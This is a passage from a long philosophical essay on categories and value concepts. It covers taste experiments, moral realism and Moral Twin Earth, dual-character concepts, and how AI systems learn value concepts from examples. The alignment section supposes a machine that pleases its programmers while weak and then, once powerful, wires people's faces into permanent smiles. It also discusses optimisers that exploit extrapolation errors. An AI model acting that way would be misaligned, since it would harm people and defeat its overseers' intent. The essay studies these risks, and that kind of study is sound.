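In a replication, *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels*, Vanek, Zhuang and Larsen (2026) tested whether the effect depends on salmon. They recruited 40 Mandarin speakers in Auckland, who tasted the salmon ice cream and ten other foods. Five of the ten were savoury foods that could pass as sweet, such as tuna yoghurt and a blue-cheese smoothie, and five were sweet foods that could pass as savoury, such as honey noodles and mashed potato with chocolate sauce. For each person, four foods had accurate labels, four had misleading ones and two had labels such as "Food item 66". People rated each food on a nine-point scale after reading its label and again after tasting it.

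The salmon result held up. With the other savoury foods, a misleadingly sweet label made people expect something pleasant, but they rated the food much less pleasant once they tasted it. They also tended to find it saltier. With the sweet foods, labels strongly affected what people expected, but tasting removed or reversed much of the difference. A broken expectation therefore doesn't always spoil food to the same extent, and can sometimes make it more pleasant. Vanek and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people liked a fruit drink more after being led to expect cough syrup.

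These results show that Nina's score for a food depends partly on what she expects, so we can add her expectation, *e*, to the rule and replace *s*(*j*, *x*) with *s*(*j*, *x*, *e*). The label also changes which foods she uses for comparison. She compares the salmon mixture with vanilla and chocolate if it is called an ice cream, and with fish pâté if it is called a savoury mousse.

These two effects are hard to distinguish using ratings alone. People who call the mixture very salty may mean that it tastes saltier to them than it would under another name, or only that it is very salty for an ice cream. Kennedy's comparison classes could explain the second meaning without any change in the taste. The strong dislike suggests that the experience itself changed, but measuring how much of the food people choose to eat would be a better test because it doesn't require them to interpret a scale.

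### The set, the rule and the responses

Whether "tasty ice cream flavour" is a natural category depends on which of three things we mean. One is the set of flavours that count as tasty in a particular context, such as pistachio and chocolate for Nina when *k* is 1. This set is hardly natural. Both flavours are cold, sweet and fatty, but so is the liquorice she can't stand. If a chemist found an unusual compound in the pistachio, she would have no reason to expect it in the chocolate. Knowing that a flavour is in the set helps us predict what Nina will order, but little else. Someone who liked only nut flavours would have a more natural set, but only because nuts already resemble one another.

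The rule that produces the set is more useful because, unlike an arbitrary rule such as "flavours whose names have more letters than the taster's surname", it helps with prediction. Findings about what people like carry over to new tasters and new foods. People tend to choose what they like, finish it, come back for more and pay extra for it. A restaurant owner who has never met Owen can predict that he will probably do these things with whatever flavours pass his threshold.

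The rule can fit any behaviour if we keep adding inputs without measuring them independently. If Nina leaves her pistachio, we can say that her expectations were wrong or that the menu had changed. The researchers in the salmon experiments avoided this problem by choosing the labels in advance and asking people what they expected before they tasted the food.

The responses themselves have the best claim to be natural. Newborn babies suck eagerly at sugar water and grimace at bitter liquids before they learn the word "tasty". Cats have a broken copy of a gene for the receptor that detects sugar, and show no preference for sweet food. Taste receptors, digestion and learning are all causal mechanisms of the kind Richard Boyd had in mind, and they make people's reactions regular enough to study. Liking is less uniform than gold, because smell, texture, temperature and memory all contribute to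 it. But a misleading label affected people's responses to salmon ice cream in Sussex and again in Auckland, so even the way liking varies with context is fairly predictable.

Philosophers call tastiness a *response-dependent property*, which means roughly that something has the property by producing a certain response in certain subjects under certain conditions. A flavour is tasty to Nina if she is disposed to enjoy it in normal conditions. Locke similarly thought of colours and tastes as powers of objects to produce sensations in us, and distinguished them from shape and size, which objects would have even if nobody sensed them.

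Response-dependence doesn't make tastiness a matter of choice. Nina can't make liquorice tasty by deciding that it is. She might come to enjoy it by eating it every week, but that would change her responses, not just her vocabulary. She can also be wrong about what is tasty to her. For example, she may dismiss a new flavour when she has a cold and find a week later that she loves it.

It is hard to say which conditions such a definition should count as normal. A heavy cold is easy to exclude, but the salmon ice cream is more difficult because people disliked it under one name and accepted it under two others. We could exclude the ice cream label because it misled people about the flavour, in which case the mixture would be acceptable and the people who disliked it would be mistaken. But people have expectations about nearly every meal, so serving everything under a label like "Food item 66"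 would not be normal either. Alternatively, we could treat the label as part of the context and say that the food is acceptable as a mousse and unpleasant as an ice cream.

### Bear fat, honey and salt

If tastiness depends on human responses, somebody who doesn't share them might have trouble predicting what counts as tasty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has used ice cream to argue that the trouble would be serious. He imagines aliens who study human evolution and learn that our ancestors needed energy and salt. The aliens predict that people who can make any food they like will want raw bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, but people actually fill their freezers with ice cream. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues, knowing how developers trained an AI would not tell us exactly what it will want.

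He had originally made the simpler claim that ice cream appeals to us because it contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could get, but a critic pointed out that this was false. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar and animal fat is nearly pure fat, so an equal mixture of the two is about 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat. Ice cream is typically about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat. A mixture of 30 per cent honey and 70 per cent animal fat also has more salt than ice cream, as well as more sugar and fat.

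Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought it strengthened his argument. People prefer a food with less sugar and fat than their ancestors could have mixed for themselves, and the preference depends on details such as whether the ice cream is frozen or melted, which have no obvious connection with what our ancestors needed. The critic suggested that very sweet food puts people off, and that cold makes ice cream taste less sweet without reducing the sugar they get. If so, the aliens were wrong to assume that more is always better. Liking can peak at a moderate amount of sugar and then decline, so the aliens would need to know where the peak is.

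Late in 2025, a blogger tested the aliens' prediction at a gathering of writers by serving bear fat on bread and crackers with honey and flaky salt. The fat was rendered to avoid the parasites in raw fat. About ten people tried the snack, and six filled in a survey rating it and ice cream out of 10.

| Person | Bear fat with honey and salt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
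| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |
| **Average** | **8.5** | **8.5** |

Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one liked them equally. This is weak evidence that the two are equally tasty. The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat, they were rating the ice cream from memory, and some of them may have enjoyed the novelty. The blogger acknowledged these problems and added that the bear fat had expensive salt and local honey, and that people may have been comparing it with ordinary ice cream.

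Yudkowsky replied that the snack was not a popular treat in supermarkets. He suspected that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong, or had never cared much for ice cream. What shops sell depends on production costs as well as taste, which weakens his point about supermarkets. Bears are dangerous and slow to breed, and nobody farms them for fat the way they farm cows for milk. Others in the discussion suggested beef tallow as a substitute, though one who cooks with it warned that it is waxy at room temperature. Several doubted that anybody could eat a whole bowl of animal fat without feeling sick.

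The aliens therefore made two predictions that need separate tests. The survey suggests that they were roughly right that people would enjoy fat, honey and salt together, but they were wrong that this would be the favourite treat of a rich society. They had a fair idea of what raises *s*, but they didn't know what else would be in the comparison class, and a flavour that scores 8 can still miss the threshold when the rest of the menu is better.

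One commenter pointed out that the survey could support the opposite of what Yudkowsky's example is meant to show. If people preferred bear fat and ate ice cream only because it was easier to make, then as they became richer and more capable they would move towards what the aliens had predicted. Yudkowsky's argument requires preferences to become harder to predict as people gain the power to satisfy them. Six volunteers are too few to show that people prefer bear fat, but the example depends on people not preferring it.

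Another commenter objected to the limits on what the aliens could know. Visitors who had come so far to study us could give people spoonfuls of fat and cream and watch what happened. They would soon learn that cream is easier to digest in large amounts, and they could see that people keep cattle. It is very hard to predict "vanilla ice cream" from the conditions of early human life alone, but much easier to predict what Nina will like next week from what she liked last week. How well an outsider can predict the category depends largely on access to the tasters. Such access also matters for machines that have to learn from human responses.

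One commenter proposed a fairer contest between two stalls in a public place, the first serving the best ice cream available and the second serving bear fat with honey and salt, and offered to bet on which would have the longer queue. Somebody objected that this would test more than taste. The salmon experiments suggest one reason, since a sign reading "bear fat" would affect what people expected before they tried it. Giving everyone an unlabelled spoonful of each before they chose would remove that influence, but people hardly ever eat dessert under those conditions.

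## Value concepts as categories

Value concepts such as "cruel", "harm" and "good" have unclear boundaries, as "sandwich" does, and some of them vary with context, as "tasty" does. But people usually treat a dispute about cruelty as one in which somebody could be wrong about more than the meaning of a word. A long queue at an ice cream stall is some evidence that the ice cream is tasty, but a large crowd at a public flogging is no evidence that flogging isn't cruel, even if everyone in the crowd enjoys it.

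Bernard Williams called concepts like "cruel", "brave" and "treacherous" *thick*, because they describe as well as evaluate. Someone who hears that an act was cruel learns that it was probably bad and that somebody probably suffered. *Thin* concepts, such as "good" and "right", evaluate but describe very little. A good act could be a rescue, an apology or a refusal to answer a question. The difference is one of degree, and "harm" falls somewhere between "cruel" and "bad". To harm someone is roughly to make them worse off, but the loss could be a finger, their savings or their reputation.

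"Harm" has all three problems that affect "sandwich" and "tasty". It is vague, because there is no exact amount of damage at which harm begins. People also disagree about its criteria, for example about whether a man is harmed if his friends mock him behind his back and he never finds out. Finally, it depends on a comparison. A worker whose firm promises her a 5 per cent rise and gives her 2 per cent is better off than before but worse off than if the firm had kept its promise.

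"Good" depends on context more than "harm" does. A good knife is sharp and a good pillow is soft, so we need to know what kind of thing the word describes. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* treats "good" and "right" as always working this way, and moral goodness as a relational property of human beings. Knowing the kind of thing doesn't settle the criteria, though, since two patients can both be discussing good doctors and still disagree about how much kindness counts.

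### Pigs, babies and Icelanders

Philosophers have looked for definitions of value concepts since Plato. In the *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates asks whether a man should return weapons to a friend who has lost his mind, and Cephalus agrees that he should not. Stich (2012), in *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation*, points out that testing definitions against counterexamples makes most sense if people already know necessary and sufficient conditions for justice without being able to state them. He thinks the typicality experiments by Eleanor Rosch and others give some reason to doubt that people know such conditions.

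But typicality is weak evidence for this, as the ratings of even numbers showed. People's unstable answers about bookends were about furniture, not justice. Stich himself says the question is still unsettled.

Stich also describes an argument he uses in class. Most of his students see nothing wrong with raising pigs for meat, provided the pigs don't suffer, but are horrified by the idea of raising human babies for rich gourmets to eat. He asks them what the morally relevant difference is. It can't be intelligence, because an adult pig is more intelligent than a baby. If the students appeal to a baby's potential, he supposes that the gourmets have altered the sperm so that the children will never be as rational as a pig. If they appeal to species, he supposes that people of Icelandic descent turn out to be a separate species, unable to have children with anyone else.

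None of this persuades the students that eating Icelanders would be acceptable. Instead, some begin to wonder whether they have been wrong about pigs, and a few have told Stich years later that they had been strict vegetarians ever since the course. People who can't explain why a burrito isn't a sandwich rarely react like this, because they can ignore the question or adopt their tax office's definition. The students take their failure to find a relevant difference as a sign that they might be doing something terrible.

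### Goodness as a property cluster

The students' reaction assumes there is something to be right or wrong about. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, explains how this could be true even if goodness has no definition or sharp boundary. He suggests that goodness is a homeostatic property cluster, like a biological species.

The cluster consists of things that satisfy important human needs. Boyd's list includes physical and medical needs and, probably, needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. He thinks these goods support one another when people have them in moderation. For example, friends look after each other in illness, and healthy people find it easier to keep up friendships. He suggests that social arrangements such as mutual respect, political democracy and access to education also help hold the goods together. An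 action or policy is morally good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens whatever keeps them together.

Boyd compares balancing human goods with designing a car. Economy, performance and comfort can conflict, but a good designer finds a combination in which none ruins the others, and new technology can then improve all of them. People similarly learn how goods fit together by trying different ways of living. Boyd thinks nobody could have understood what democracy contributes before the first limited democracies existed.

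The cluster could explain why rival moral theories agree about most real cases. Suppose one theory gives health three times as much weight as control over one's life, and another does the reverse. Policy X scores 8 for health and 7 for control, and policy Y scores 3 and 4. The first theory gives X 31 points and Y 13, and the second gives X 29 and Y 15, so both rank X higher. Now suppose the policy that is better for health is worse for control, with X scoring 8 and 2 and Y scoring 3 and 6. The first theory still ranks X higher, by 26 to 15, but the second ranks Y higher, by 21 to 14. Philosophers often invent cases of this second kind, and Boyd thinks some of them have no correct answer.

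He regards such indeterminacy as a consequence of his view, not a problem for it. He compares it to the indeterminacy of "healthier than". Medical research can settle some doubtful cases, sometimes in surprising ways, but in others no further fact would show which of two patients is healthier. Researchers who needed a precise rule for a statistical study would choose one that didn't favour either treatment, without claiming to have discovered where health begins.

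Boyd doesn't treat every hard case as indeterminate, however. Some are hard because moral questions are complicated and powerful people have an interest in certain answers. The doctrine of the divine right of kings, for example, served kings and aristocrats. Boyd argues that it could persuade others only because talk of rights was often enough connected with their real needs.

The proposal depends on the claim that human goods tend to occur together, which Boyd accepts is an optimistic empirical claim. If a government could keep people healthy, sociable and artistically productive for centuries while giving them no control over their lives, human goods would be less closely linked than he supposes.

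Clustering also can't be what makes the members good. Poverty, illness and fear sustain one another too, and a sociologist might learn a lot by studying them as a group. Boyd's cluster differs in that its members satisfy human needs. Someone who doubts that goodness consists in satisfying human needs won't be persuaded by learning that the things that satisfy them tend to occur together.

### Moral Twin Earth

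Boyd answers that people have been talking about the cluster all along when they use the word "good", whatever they believed about it. On his view, "good" refers to the cluster much as "water" refers to H2O, because the cluster influences how people use the word. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to this with a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth. Väyrynen sets out their objection and tries to answer it in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*.

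Imagine that people on Earth tend to call an action good if it produces the most happiness overall. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "good" to decide what to do and whom to blame, but they apply it to actions whose principle they could will as a universal law. So a different property guides the use of "good" on each planet.

A visitor from Earth says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and her host says that it would not. Most people who consider the case think that the two disagree. But if "good" referred to whatever guides its use, they would be talking about different properties and wouldn't contradict each other, just as an Earthling who says "this is water" doesn't contradict a Twin Earthling who says "this isn't water" about a glass of H2O. Horgan and Timmons therefore conclude that "good" doesn't get its reference in the way that "water" does.

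"Sandwich" would be more like "water" in this respect. If the inhabitants of another planet also used "sandwich" for tacos, a visitor would notice the difference in usage and take it into account when ordering.

Väyrynen's reply relies on a condition Boyd had already placed on reference. Roughly, a word refers to a property only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. So it matters how the two communities would use "good" if they kept reasoning well and without bias. If their uses would converge, they were probably referring to the same property from the start and had different theories of it. In that case they do disagree, as Horgan and Timmons say they do.

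Väyrynen argues that if two communities' uses of "good" would never converge, the communities must differ in some important way. Perhaps "good" doesn't play the same role in their lives, or one community started with beliefs too far from the truth, or one reasons less reliably. In each case, he says, it is no longer obvious that they mean the same thing by "good", so we shouldn't trust our intuitions about whether they disagree.

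The reply works well if the communities would converge. It is less convincing if they would not, because it assumes that at most one of them is on the right track, which a realist believes but a critic may deny. A critic can also say that the visitor and her host plainly disagree as long as each uses "good" to decide whether to kill the innocent person, however their beliefs developed. Väyrynen accepts that the intuition that they disagree depends heavily on "good" having the same practical role in both communities. He doesn't try to settle whether Boyd's condition on reference is correct.

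Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, discusses a blunter reply: accepting that the two communities don't really disagree. "Good" would then resemble "tasty" as contextualists understand it. The visitor and her host could both be right and still be in conflict over what to do, as Nina and Owen are when they have to share a tub of ice cream, although it is harder to compromise over a killing.

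"Harm" may be easier to defend than "good". Sean Holland extended the moral twin earth argument to theories on which moral value is response-dependent. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that his extension fails for more basic notions, such as harm and benefit. This is plausible for simple cases. A community that sees no harm in a broken leg is much harder to imagine than two communities that disagree about when it is right to break one.

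### Can an outsider see what cruel acts have in common?

Boyd's account implies that a careful observer could discover what good things have in common by studying people. In a 1981 essay, John McDowell argued that this need not be possible for value concepts. He was criticising the idea that a concept like "cruel" consists of a neutral description plus an attitude of disapproval. If it did, an outsider who didn't understand the disapproval could learn the description and then pick out new examples of cruelty as reliably as anyone else.

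McDowell accepted that moral differences depend on non-moral ones. As Stich explains, two cases that are alike in every non-moral respect must also be morally alike. But cruel acts may still not all resemble one another in a way that an outsider would notice. Philosophers call this possibility *shapelessness*.

Suppose an outsider has a list of cruel acts that includes pulling the wings off a fly, mimicking a boy's stammer and refusing to speak to a child for a month. These acts share no physical movement, and the last involves hardly any. Pain doesn't separate them from other acts either, because a dentist may cause more of it than someone who mimics a stammer. The outsider could do better by saying that cruel people cause suffering needlessly and don't mind doing so. But to apply "needlessly" she has to know which purposes justify suffering, and people who disagree about whether animal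 experiments or long prison sentences are cruel often disagree about which purposes do.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied by asking how anyone could learn such a concept. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts cruel and then applies the word to acts that nobody has discussed with her. They argued that she must therefore have recognised some pattern in the examples.

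If acts differed in just 20 yes-or-no features, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible kinds of act, and a child who had heard verdicts on a thousand of them would know the verdict for only about one in a thousand. If coin tosses had decided the verdicts, she could infer nothing about the rest from those she had heard, and she would get about half of them wrong. Children do far better than that, so the verdicts must follow some pattern.

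McDowell's defenders must concede that cruel acts share a pattern, because otherwise they couldn't explain how people learn the word "cruel". They can still say that the pattern includes human responses and interests, as it does for tasty flavours. An outsider who ignores people's responses may therefore find no pattern in cruel acts.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument establishes only that there is some pattern. The pattern might be a weighted combination of dozens of features that nobody could write down, and it might not interest a creature that didn't care about suffering. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit hold that moral terms get their meanings from their roles in "folk morality", much as terms for mental states get theirs from their roles in folk psychology. An act is right if it has the property that plays the role of rightness. An outsider would have to learn a lot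 of folk morality to find that property, so Jackson and Pettit come close to admitting that she has to understand the evaluative outlook.

Much of the dispute is about whether an outsider needs to share an outlook or only understand it. Boyd thinks that most people recognise what is good or bad for others through sympathy, so a person without sympathy would be bad at it, much as a person with poor eyesight is bad at recognising faces. He allows that some con artists and sociopaths may do this using a theory of human psychology instead. If he is right, a person can learn what hurts people without caring whether they are hurt.

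### The scientist who doesn't care about science

Evaluation also affects categories whose names don't sound evaluative. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that some concepts have a *dual character*, meaning there are two standards for membership. One consists of concrete features. A scientist, for example, runs experiments, analyses data and writes papers. The other is an abstract value those activities usually serve, in this case the pursuit of empirical knowledge.

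Phillips and Plunkett (2023) describe the main evidence in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*. Participants read about George, who runs experiments for a company but has no interest in finding the correct answers. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and how much they agreed that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. For concepts like "scientist", average agreement with both statements was just above the midpoint.

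Participants responded differently to other concepts. They also read about Laura, a pharmacist who fills prescriptions only for the pay. For jobs like hers, they agreed with the first kind of statement and rejected the second. For natural kinds, in cases like a striped zoo animal with a donkey's DNA, they did the opposite.

People who disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich usually favour different criteria. If Knobe and his colleagues are right, one person can accept two criteria for "scientist" at once, and neither is a mistake. She could call George a scientist on a census form but deny that he is one when choosing whom to admire. Asking her to pick one criterion would remove part of the concept.

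Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual-character concepts are a distinct type. In the first of three new studies, they found that words supposed to lack a dual character often produced the same double agreement. In the second, words supposed to have a dual character produced it only in some cases. In the third, which used the original descriptions, they found that the surrounding conversation could change the result.

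Phillips and Plunkett also found that the original averages were misleading, because most of the supposed dual-character concepts didn't produce the pattern individually. If one word scored 6 and 3 on the two statements and another scored 3 and 6, each statement would average 4.5, although neither word scored similarly on the two. They suggest that people use many words flexibly and that context affects which standard they apply. That explanation still allows for two criteria, one involving a value, but it doesn't require a special kind of concept.

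People's ideas about how things should be even affect their concepts of animals. In *How "is" shapes "ought" for folk-biological concepts*, Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022) found across four studies with 591 participants that people often explain a common feature by its function, such as stripes that provide camouflage. These explanations influenced which animals people considered typical, and predicted which features people thought the animals ought to have. Saying that a zebra "should" have stripes does not imply a moral duty, so it is a much weaker kind of evaluation than the one in "cruel".

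### A map of moral principles

Martin Peterson has proposed treating moral principles as regions in a conceptual space. Each point in the space is a situation that calls for a moral choice, and situations that people consider morally similar lie close together. Some situations are paradigm cases of a principle, and a new case falls under the principle with the nearest paradigm, just as a colour falls under the category with the nearest prototype. His five principles for judging technology concern costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness.

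Critics objected that there may be no shared space. When asked how similar two cases are, one person may think of catastrophic risks and another of fairness, and averaging their answers would then make no sense.

Steven Verheyen and Peterson tested this with 475 engineering students in Texas and kept the answers of 392 who passed checks on attention and effort. The students read ten cases, two for each principle. The two for autonomy, for example, concerned internet censorship in China and fracking in the United States. Each student rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs and chose a principle for each case. About half rated the pairs first.

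A computer program then arranged the cases so that the distances between them matched the average ratings as closely as possible. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle ended up near each other, whichever task the students had done first. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases were mixed together. For all ten cases, the students most often chose the principle the researchers had intended.

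Individual students agreed much less. Only 9 per cent chose the intended principle for all ten cases, and the average correlation between two students' similarity ratings was 0.29 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other. The averaged ratings, by contrast, had a reliability of 0.99, but averaging over so many people would produce a high figure even if they had little in common. On the standard formula, 173 people whose ratings correlate at 0.29 give a reliability of

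173 × 0.29 / (1 + 172 × 0.29) ≈ 0.99,

and a correlation of only 0.05 would still give about 0.90. The critics were therefore wrong if they meant that people's similarity judgements have nothing in common, but right that individuals differ a great deal.

The data also support the map's pairing of similar cases better than its placement of the principles relative to one another. When the researchers kept just one case for each principle, most of the resulting maps did no better than maps of shuffled ratings. The researchers had also picked the cases as clear examples of five principles, which makes clusters more likely.

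Using several paradigms for each principle gives the regions thick boundaries. Verheyen and Peterson suggest that the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* could fall in one of these boundaries if students knew what a delay would have cost, since both precaution and cost-benefit analysis would then seem relevant. The map can also show when someone applies different principles to cases she considers alike.

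It can't show that her judgements of similarity are right, and the researchers don't claim it can. A survey of slave owners might have produced an equally stable map that placed slavery far from the paradigm cases of unfairness.

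## Whether edge cases matter when a machine learns a value concept

An engineer could use answers like the Texas students' to teach a machine what counts as fair or harmful. The machine would learn the students' mistakes, and it would have to classify situations that none of them had considered. People who work on *AI alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, disagree about how much those unfamiliar cases matter.

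### What pictures of smiles leave open

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky criticises a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive, so that human happiness rewarded them. Yudkowsky had warned that such a machine might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so a tiny picture of a smile would not fool it.

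Yudkowsky answers that telling a smiley face from a human face is the easy part. A machine can notice the difference and still put both in the category it has learned, because its examples don't establish which differences matter. A grid of nine pixels, each black or white, can show 2⁹, or 512, pictures. If a programmer labels 100 of them as smiles or non-smiles, the other 412 can be sorted in 2⁴¹² ways, a number with 125 digits, and all of these ways fit the programmer's labels.

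Many categories can fit the same set of examples, and a learner can choose between them only if it favours some in advance, as people favour "green" over "grue". Researchers call this preference the learner's *inductive bias*. A machine whose bias differs from ours can classify every example as we do and still classify nearly all other cases differently.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he has never managed to trace to a source. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but did no better than chance when the US Army tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test photographs had the same difference in weather, so they didn't reveal the problem.

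Whether a picture of a smile counts as a smile also depends on the task. Somebody sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling. Hibbard would exclude the microscopic faces because he knows what he wants the machine to do. Yudkowsky thinks people make such judgements so easily that they don't notice how much they rely on their own values.

New technology can also raise questions that nobody had in mind when labelling the examples. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought over whether to end her life support. Yudkowsky points out that labelled photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody then was on life support, so the considerations that divided her family had no influence on the labels.

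He adds a case in which the machine learns Hibbard's concept of a smile perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles. These may be clear examples of smiles, so the mistake was making smiles the goal, and a more accurate boundary for "smile" would not have prevented this outcome.

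### A frozen brain

Another of Yudkowsky's examples concerns the category "person". Some programmers train a machine on their own judgements about what is a person, but they don't think to include a brain frozen in the hope of reviving it. The brain doesn't move or speak, and by many simple measures it is more like a rock than the people in the examples, so the simplest category that fits the examples will probably leave it out. Yudkowsky thinks we should presume that the brain is a person until somebody shows otherwise, but a machine could reach that conclusion only if it had information about what people care about and why.

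A frozen brain is a borderline person. Many people would say that its owner is dead, but informed people would still argue about it. Microscopic smiley faces are unlike anything in the training examples, but they aren't close to the boundary as people draw it, because nobody would hesitate to say that they are not happy people. Writers on alignment use "edge case" for both, which makes it easy to assume that a machine will go wrong only where people find the question hard.

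A machine can sometimes act sensibly in a borderline case without settling the category. Suppose that destroying a person is 100,000 times as bad as keeping the freezer running. The machine should then leave it running if the chance that the brain is a person is more than 1 in 100,000. Even a machine that was 99 per cent sure that the brain was not a person would protect it. This doesn't help if the machine's concept makes it almost certain of the wrong answer, as Yudkowsky fears. Somebody also still has to tell the machine how bad it is to destroy a person.

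### Clusters and cutting planes

Wentworth, one of the two researchers behind natural latents, is more hopeful that machines will share our concepts. In *The Plan* (2022), an annual update on his research, he writes that he used to concentrate on getting AI systems to learn human values. He now thinks researchers should find out by experiment which goals a system can naturally express in its own concepts. Candidates include human values and *corrigibility*, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

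A reader of the update doubted that natural concepts would be enough. The reader wrote that a machine will learn the concept "tree", but whether it accidentally kills everyone may depend on whether a palm is a tree, or whether a copse counts as full of trees. Even a natural concept may give no natural answer to such questions.

The reply was that definitions are the wrong way to represent what words mean. Words refer to clusters of similar things, and a definition marks off a cluster with something like flat planes, which works badly at the edges. The natural abstraction is the cluster, or more exactly a summary of it, such as its centre and spread. This way of talking comes from earlier writing such as *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, which argues that almost any simple definition has exceptions, and that pointing them out is nitpicking if the definition still leads listeners to the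 right cluster.

The reader accepted that values form natural clusters but thought disputed boundaries would matter once the machine had to act. If someone tells it to clear a field but spare the trees, it has to either cut down a palm or leave it standing. A machine's summary of a cluster varies a little with its training data, so machines trained on different data could decide differently. The reader suspected that most of the danger lies in these boundary cases, partly because people also misunderstand one another when they draw boundaries differently, and partly because such cases are hard to learn from data or to test.

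The reader also vaguely suspected that many dimensions make this worse. The example of the two kinds of beetle that differed on four measurements supports this. Two students each study their own 100 beetles of each kind, average the measurements, and assign every new beetle to the kind with the nearer average. They will disagree on roughly 0.6 per cent of new beetles. If they also record 796 measurements unrelated to the kind, they will disagree on 11 per cent. If they each study 10,000 beetles of each kind, the figure falls back to about 0.6 per cent.

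The two kinds are equally distinct in all three cases, so a natural cluster doesn't guarantee that two learners will draw its boundary in the same place. More data of the same sort brings their boundaries closer together, but it doesn't show that they classify the palm correctly. The correct classification depends on the purpose, as it does for burritos in Shrewsbury and Albany. Somebody who wants shade may want to keep a palm that somebody planting a native wood would remove, and the tree cluster contains no information about whose instructions the machine is following.

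Still, cutting down the wrong palm destroys only one palm. Such a mistake would be as serious as the reader fears only if the machine repeated it on a huge scale or nobody could undo it. Both are more likely when a machine searches hard for the best way to achieve a goal.

### Too much sugar

Suppose that how much people like an ice cream, out of 10, depends only on its sugar content. At *s* per cent sugar, the true score is

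10 − (*s* − 16)²/16,

so people like 16 per cent best. A machine knows their scores only for ice creams with 8, 10 and 12 per cent sugar, which are 6, 7.75 and 9. It fits the best straight line to these, which is about 0.75*s* + 0.08.

| Sugar | True score | Score predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 7.75 | 7.6 |
| 12% | 9 | 9.1 |
| 16% | 10 | 12.1 |
| 20% | 9 | 15.1 |
| 30% | −2.25 | 22.6 |
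| 100% | −431 | 75.1 |

Between 8 and 12 per cent, the line is off by at most 0.17. A shop that used it only to predict sales of its current flavours might never notice a problem. But if the machine searches for the recipe with the highest predicted score, it will recommend pure sugar, because the line keeps rising. The true scores soon drop below zero, which means people would rather have nothing.

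If a flavour has to score 7 to count as tasty ice cream, the tasty range runs from about 9.1 to 22.9 per cent sugar. Lowering the standard to 6.5 widens the range to between 8.5 and 23.5 per cent. Pure sugar is far outside both ranges, so the choice of standard makes no difference to a machine that is pushing the sugar content towards 100 per cent.

Choosing the option with the highest predicted score favours overestimates even when the predictions have no systematic error. Suppose ten recipes are equally good and each prediction is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The recipe with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average. With 1,000 equally good recipes, that average rises to about 3.2 points. The more options a machine compares, the more it is likely to overrate the one it chooses.

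The reply about clusters is only partly reassuring. A machine asked to find a typical tree can stay near the middle of the cluster, where learners agree. But the best examples of "good" and "tasty" things, like the best diet foods, may be far from the average, so a machine asked for the best possible outcome moves away from the cases it learned from.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to keep the machine close to familiar cases. If it may go only 2 percentage points beyond the sweetest ice cream that people have scored, it will choose 14 per cent sugar, which scores 9.75. That is better than anything it was trained on, though not the best available. A limit of 20 per cent gives a score of 9, no worse than the best training example, and a limit of 28 per cent gives a score of 1. This precaution is harder to apply when many properties matter, because somebody has to decide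 which of them count towards distance from the familiar cases.

The machine could also consider several hypotheses. One alternative to the line is a curve on which every extra 2 percentage points of sugar halves the gap between the score and 10. It predicts scores of 6, 8 and 9 for the three training examples, each within 0.25 of the actual score. A cautious machine that judged each recipe by the lower of the two predictions would still choose pure sugar, because neither prediction ever falls as sugar increases. If it also considered the curve that fits the three scores exactly, which here is the true one, it would choose about 17.5 per cent sugar, with a true score of nearly 9.9. This kind of caution works only if at least one hypothesis predicts low enough scores for the bad recipes.

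Asking people is more reliable in this example because the line predicts a score of about 23 for 30 per cent sugar, while the levelling curve predicts almost 10. A machine that detects this difference and asks somebody to taste a sample will learn that both predictions are wrong.

*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* describes a standard way to track disagreements between hypotheses about a yes-or-no category. The learner keeps the most general and the most specific hypotheses that fit the examples. A new example that doesn't belong narrows the general hypotheses just enough to exclude it, and one that does belong widens the specific hypotheses just enough to include it. For "smile", the most specific hypothesis might require a living human face, and the most general might accept any curve with raised ends. A microscopic smiley face fits only the general one, so the machine can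 detect the disagreement and ask whether the face counts as a smile. If the two sets converge on one hypothesis, the learner has found the right concept, provided that concept was among its initial hypotheses.

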